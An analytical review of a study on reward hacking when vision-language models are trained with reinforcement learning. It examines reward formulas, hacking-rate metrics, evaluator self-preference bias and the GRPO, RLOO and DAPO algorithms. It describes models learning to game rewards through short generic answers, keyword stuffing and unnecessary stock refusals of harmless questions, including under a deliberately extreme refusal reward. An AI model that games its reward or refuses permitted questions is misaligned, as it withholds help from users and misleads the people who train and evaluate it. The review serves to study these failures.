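Qwen3.5-397B listed what was visible in each training image, with 19 entries on average. The program calculates $v$, the share of these entries that the response mentions, and $u$, the share of the response's content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference. (When the model refuses a risky question, both terms count for only 30%.)

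The table applies the three rewards to four possible responses to a harmless question.

| Response | Outcome | Answer keywords | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer, 60 words | 1.00 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| The same answer plus ten irrelevant objects from the list | 0.90 | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| Generic sentence, 10 words | 1.50 | 1.17 | −0.43 |
| Stock refusal, 8 words | −1.48 | −0.26 | −1.86 |

(The calculation assumes that the reference has 40 distinct words, of which the accurate answer uses 16, the generic sentence 2 and the refusal 1. The accurate answer has 24 content words and mentions 6 of 19 listed objects, and 6 of its content words appear in neither the list nor the reference. The other two responses have no content words in either. Each list entry is one word.)

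The outcome reward scores the generic sentence highest because it is short. The answer-keyword reward scores the accurate answer highest. The evidence reward adds 0.28 for naming ten objects irrelevant to the question. It also penalises correct words that are missing from both texts, such as "bike" where the list has "bicycle".

### Counting hacked responses

Qwen3-VL-235B, a larger model from the same family, evaluated each response using the image, question, risk label and reference. It was instructed to label a response as hacking if the response was generic or irrelevant, refused unnecessarily, or otherwise put looking safe ahead of being useful. The hacking rate is the share of the trained model's responses with this label.

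None of the listed criteria directly covers dangerous answers to risky questions, so the rate mostly measures unhelpfulness. A model that answered every dangerous question in detail might score well.

A high hacking rate could come from a model that was already unhelpful before reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues therefore also report a newly rewarded failure rate, which counts only the questions on which the trained model's response earns a higher training reward than the fine-tuned model's response:

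$$\text{newly rewarded failure rate} = P\big(\text{hacking} \mid r(y_{\text{trained}}) > r(y_{\text{fine-tuned}})\big)$$

Suppose two trained models each answer 100 questions, and each earns a higher reward than before on 50 of them.

| Model | Hacked, reward rose | Hacked, reward did not rise | Hacking rate | Newly rewarded failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 40% | 20% |
| B | 30 | 10 | 40% | 60% |

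Models A and B have the same hacking rate. But model A earned most of its reward increases with good responses, so the reward probably didn't cause most of its failures. Model B earned most of its increases by hacking. A newly rewarded failure rate above the hacking rate therefore suggests that training strengthened the failures.

The newly rewarded rate doesn't prove that the failures are new, because it doesn't account for whether the fine-tuned model's response was also hacking. For example, if the fine-tuned model refuses a harmless question in 20 words and the trained model refuses it in 8, the reward rises by 0.12 and the refusal counts as newly rewarded. A direct test would count the questions on which only the trained model's response was hacking. Yao and colleagues name four settings in which the newly rewarded rate was the higher of the two: the 2B and 32B models, each with the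 outcome and answer-keyword rewards. They don't discuss the two middle sizes.

A paired comparison gives better evidence about the effect of training. The evaluator sees the fine-tuned and trained responses together and scores each from 0 to 10. The evaluator's instructions call for a low score when a model helpfully answers a risky question.

The choice of evaluator is a weakness, because judges can favour models related to them. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reported that all the vision-language judges it tested favoured their own outputs, and that nine of 12 pairings within the Qwen family also showed a positive preference. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

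If the evaluator favoured all Qwen models equally, the effect would largely cancel out here, since every response came from a Qwen3-VL model. A preference for particular wording could still skew the comparison. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that links a judge's self-preference to how predictable the text is to that judge. The answer-keyword reward pulls the model's wording towards references that were written by another Qwen model and are also given to the evaluator. Some of the improvement under this reward could therefore reflect familiar wording rather than better answers. Yao and colleagues didn't compare the evaluator's labels with human judgements, although Zhao and colleagues did so for their consistency judge.

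### Results by reward and model size

The table gives the hacking rate without ambiguous questions. The last two columns come from the paired comparison for models trained with answer keywords.

| Size | Outcome | Answer keywords | Evidence | Mean change in score | Responses scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | +0.21 | 40.0% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | +0.48 | 35.3% |
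| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | +0.01 | 41.7% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | +0.22 | 26.4% |

Larger models hacked less under all three rewards, and answer keywords lowered the hacking rate at every size. With the outcome reward, though, almost all the improvement came between 2B and 8B, and going from 8B to 32B lowered the rate by less than a percentage point.

Some of the benefit of size may predate reinforcement learning, since a larger model probably gives fewer generic answers from the start. The paired comparison accounts for this by comparing each model with its own fine-tuned version. Under the outcome reward, the mean score fell by 0.98 at 2B and 0.64 at 32B. The drop was about a third smaller in the larger model, while the hacking rate was less than half that of the smaller one.

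At 32B, 54.9% of responses under the outcome reward scored lower than before, but the evaluator labelled only 18.3% as hacking. More than a third of all responses therefore got worse without meeting the evaluator's definition of hacking. With answer keywords, the average score rose slightly at each size, by only 0.01 on a ten-point scale at 8B.

Yao and colleagues stress that even the best model did worse on 26.4% of questions. But two responses sampled from the same model before training would also differ, and one would often score lower than the other. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of the 26.4% is harm from training.

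The outcome reward was bound to do badly in some respects because its designers built it to encourage refusal. The right decision earns 6 points more than the wrong one on a risky question, but only 3 points more on a harmless one. A model that can't tell the two apart therefore maximises its expected behaviour score by refusing whenever the chance that the question is risky is above one third. The surplus boxes in VLM-R1, by contrast, were an unintended effect of its reward.

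GRPO, however, removes most of this asymmetry. All eight responses to a question share its risk label, and normalising rewards within the group makes a gap of 6 points count about as much as a gap of 3. Harmless questions outnumber risky ones by 415 to 234, so training without ambiguous questions should favour answering overall.

The length penalty is a more likely cause of the hacking on these questions, though the paper doesn't discuss it. When no response to a harmless question is a refusal, the responses usually differ in reward only because of their length. Four answers of 40, 80, 120 and 160 words get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, regardless of content. Training would then produce short, generic answers, which the evaluator counts as hacking. The penalty would also explain why so many responses got worse without being hacked. Breaking down the hacked responses into refusals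 and generic answers would test this explanation, but the paper doesn't provide that breakdown.

Adding ambiguous questions raised the hacking rate further. Under the outcome reward, it rose from 42.6% to 48.1% for the 2B model and from 33.2% to 39.3% for the 4B model. Yao and colleagues attribute the rise to the reward rather than to harder questions. The outcome reward does conflict with the references on ambiguous questions, because it gives 1.5 points more for refusing than for answering.

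But the answer-keyword reward, which gives a higher score for answering, produced nearly the same rise at 2B, from 25.5% to 30.6%. The incentive to refuse can't explain that increase. More than a third of the test questions were also now ambiguous, and such questions may be harder to answer well.

The evidence reward led to more hacking than the answer-keyword reward did at every size, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. On a test of 320 questions, that is about 7 to 11 responses. Treating the runs as independent samples gives each gap a 95% margin of error of 5 to 7 points, so no single gap is convincing. If the choice of reward made no difference, all four gaps would still be in the same direction about one time in eight. The paper reports no repeat runs.

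Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to keyword stuffing, in which the model mentions visible objects without using them. The formula does reward this, but it also subtracts up to 1.6 points for words outside the two texts, more than twice the maximum bonus for naming objects. This penalty could also have damaged the answers. A run with only the bonus or only the penalty would show which one was responsible.

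### Format rewards and a model judge on charts

Yao and colleagues also trained the 2B model on questions about charts. When they rewarded only format, the reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold, and the evaluator's average score for the responses fell. They take this as evidence that reward hacking extends beyond safety questions.

The two multiples are hard to compare without their starting values, which the paper doesn't state. For example, a format reward that starts at 0.20 can rise 4.7-fold to 0.94, but accuracy that starts at 0.60 can't double because its maximum is 1. The paper also reports the gain in accuracy per unit of reward, which was 0.172 for the format reward and 0.724 to 0.769 for rewards that check the answer. This ratio depends on the scale of the rewards, so doubling every reward would halve it.

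The experiment confirms that a rising reward is weak evidence of accuracy when the reward doesn't check the answer. The fall in judged quality is more worrying, but its cause is unclear because the paper doesn't give the formula for this reward or describe the chart questions.

For a different version of the evidence reward, they replaced the word lists with a model judge:

$$R_{\text{judge}} = 0.5\,b + 3\sqrt{c} + 0.5\,g + s$$

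The judge reads the response alongside the image and decides whether its main claims rest on what the image shows. The score $g$ is +2 if they do, +0.5 if they partly do and −2 if they don't. Refusals skip the judge and get 0. An irrelevant list of objects should no longer raise the score, because the judge's instructions warn against responses that merely repeat what is in the image.

On charts, adding the judge lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues contrast this with the rise from 25.5% to 27.7% on safety questions and conclude that whether visual evidence helps depends on how reliable the checker is. They say they varied only the checker, but the tasks were also different.

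| Task | Evidence checked with keywords | Evidence checked by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety questions | 25.5% → 27.7% | not reported |
| Charts | not reported | 10.0% → 8.5% |

Filling either missing cell would help separate the effect of the checker from that of the task. Visual evidence may be more useful on charts with any checker, because the answer is usually printed or drawn in the image, whereas a decision to refuse often depends on the request. The paper also doesn't measure how often either checker is right, so it is a plausible assumption that one is reliable and the other isn't.

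The chart result has a more serious problem, which is that the same model, Qwen3-VL-235B, served as both the judge in the reward and the evaluator. (One appendix states that the evaluator never took part in training, but another describes its use in this reward.) *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that training against an AI judge passes on the judge's blind spots and lets a model learn to produce answers that the judge scores highly. If the judge misreads a chart in the same way as the trained model, it may reward the mistake in training and accept it in the evaluation. Xia and colleagues' caption filter was not independent either, since the model in training screened its own captions. The drop of 1.5 points may be real, but a different evaluator would have to confirm it.

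### Three algorithms under an extreme reward

The last experiment compares GRPO with two related algorithms. The first, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), is an older method that Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, adapted to language models as a simpler alternative to Proximal Policy Optimization. It compares each response with the average of the others in its group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

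Unlike GRPO, it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so larger differences in reward produce larger advantages.

Gao and colleagues also used DAPO, a modified GRPO, in their mathematics experiments. *DAPO* (2025) raises the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% so that training can strengthen rare responses faster. It also replaces groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect with new samples, gives equal weight to every token rather than every response, and treats overlong responses separately. On AIME 2024, a text-only model scored 50 with these changes, compared with 30 with plain GRPO.

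Yao and colleagues tested the algorithms with a reward that no developer would use. A response earns +5 if it is exactly "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", +1 if it only contains "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 otherwise. Responses longer than 15 words lose 0.5 for every five additional words. The reward does not depend on the risk label, so the best strategy is to give that exact refusal to every prompt.

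Suppose one response in a group of eight is the stock phrase and the other seven are 100-word answers. The phrase scores 5 and each answer scores −9.5. GRPO gives the phrase an advantage of +2.65, and RLOO gives it +14.5. If the answers were short enough to score −1 each, the phrase's advantage would stay at +2.65 under GRPO but drop to +6 under RLOO. The optimiser may partly offset this difference by rescaling the updates. But the KL penalty has the same weight of 0.04 in both methods, so it restrains RLOO less when the rewards are this large.

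They trained models of three sizes on 500 questions and tested them on another 500.

| Algorithm | Hacking rate, 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% | 48–53% | 48–53% |
| RLOO | 67–68% | 67–68% | 67–68% |
| DAPO | 67.2% | 48.5% | 45.5% |

(For GRPO and RLOO, the text gives only the range over the three sizes.)

At 8B, DAPO had the lowest rate, as the paper notes later, although the abstract calls GRPO "consistently most resistant". The gap between DAPO and GRPO could be as small as 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error for 500 questions, so DAPO's lead isn't established. Only RLOO was clearly worse at that size.

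RLOO's nearly constant rate may be the highest the test allows. A model that answers everything with the stock phrase is right on every risky question, so its hacking rate can't exceed the share of harmless questions. The paper doesn't give that share for this test, but if it was about two thirds, a complete collapse would produce a rate of about 67%, which DAPO also reached at 2B. If this explanation is right, RLOO collapsed at every size, but the figures can't show whether larger models took longer to collapse.

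GRPO's lower rate may also mean that it learned more slowly. At 2B, the training reward rose fastest with RLOO and slowest with GRPO, and every run made two passes through the data. With more training, GRPO might have reached the same refusals. Slower learning protects a model from a bad reward, but it would also delay the benefit of a good one. Yao and colleagues advise developers to avoid RLOO when the reward is exploitable, but they did not compare the algorithms at equal reward or with the better rewards from their main experiment.

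That advice doesn't conflict with Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that RLOO is relatively robust to noise in the reward. The extreme reward favours the same phrase on every question, so it isn't noisy.

The DAPO results are difficult to interpret because the run may have left out most of the algorithm. Yao and colleagues list two settings for it, equal weighting of tokens and a clipping range of 0.2, and say that everything else matched GRPO. In Swift, the training library they used, developers must switch on the higher clipping limit and the resampling separately, according to the *DAPO* documentation, and *Command Line Parameters* lists both as off by default. As described, the run was GRPO with a different weighting of long and short responses. Yao and colleagues credit DAPO's improvement at larger sizes to its separate clipping limits, which these settings don't activate.
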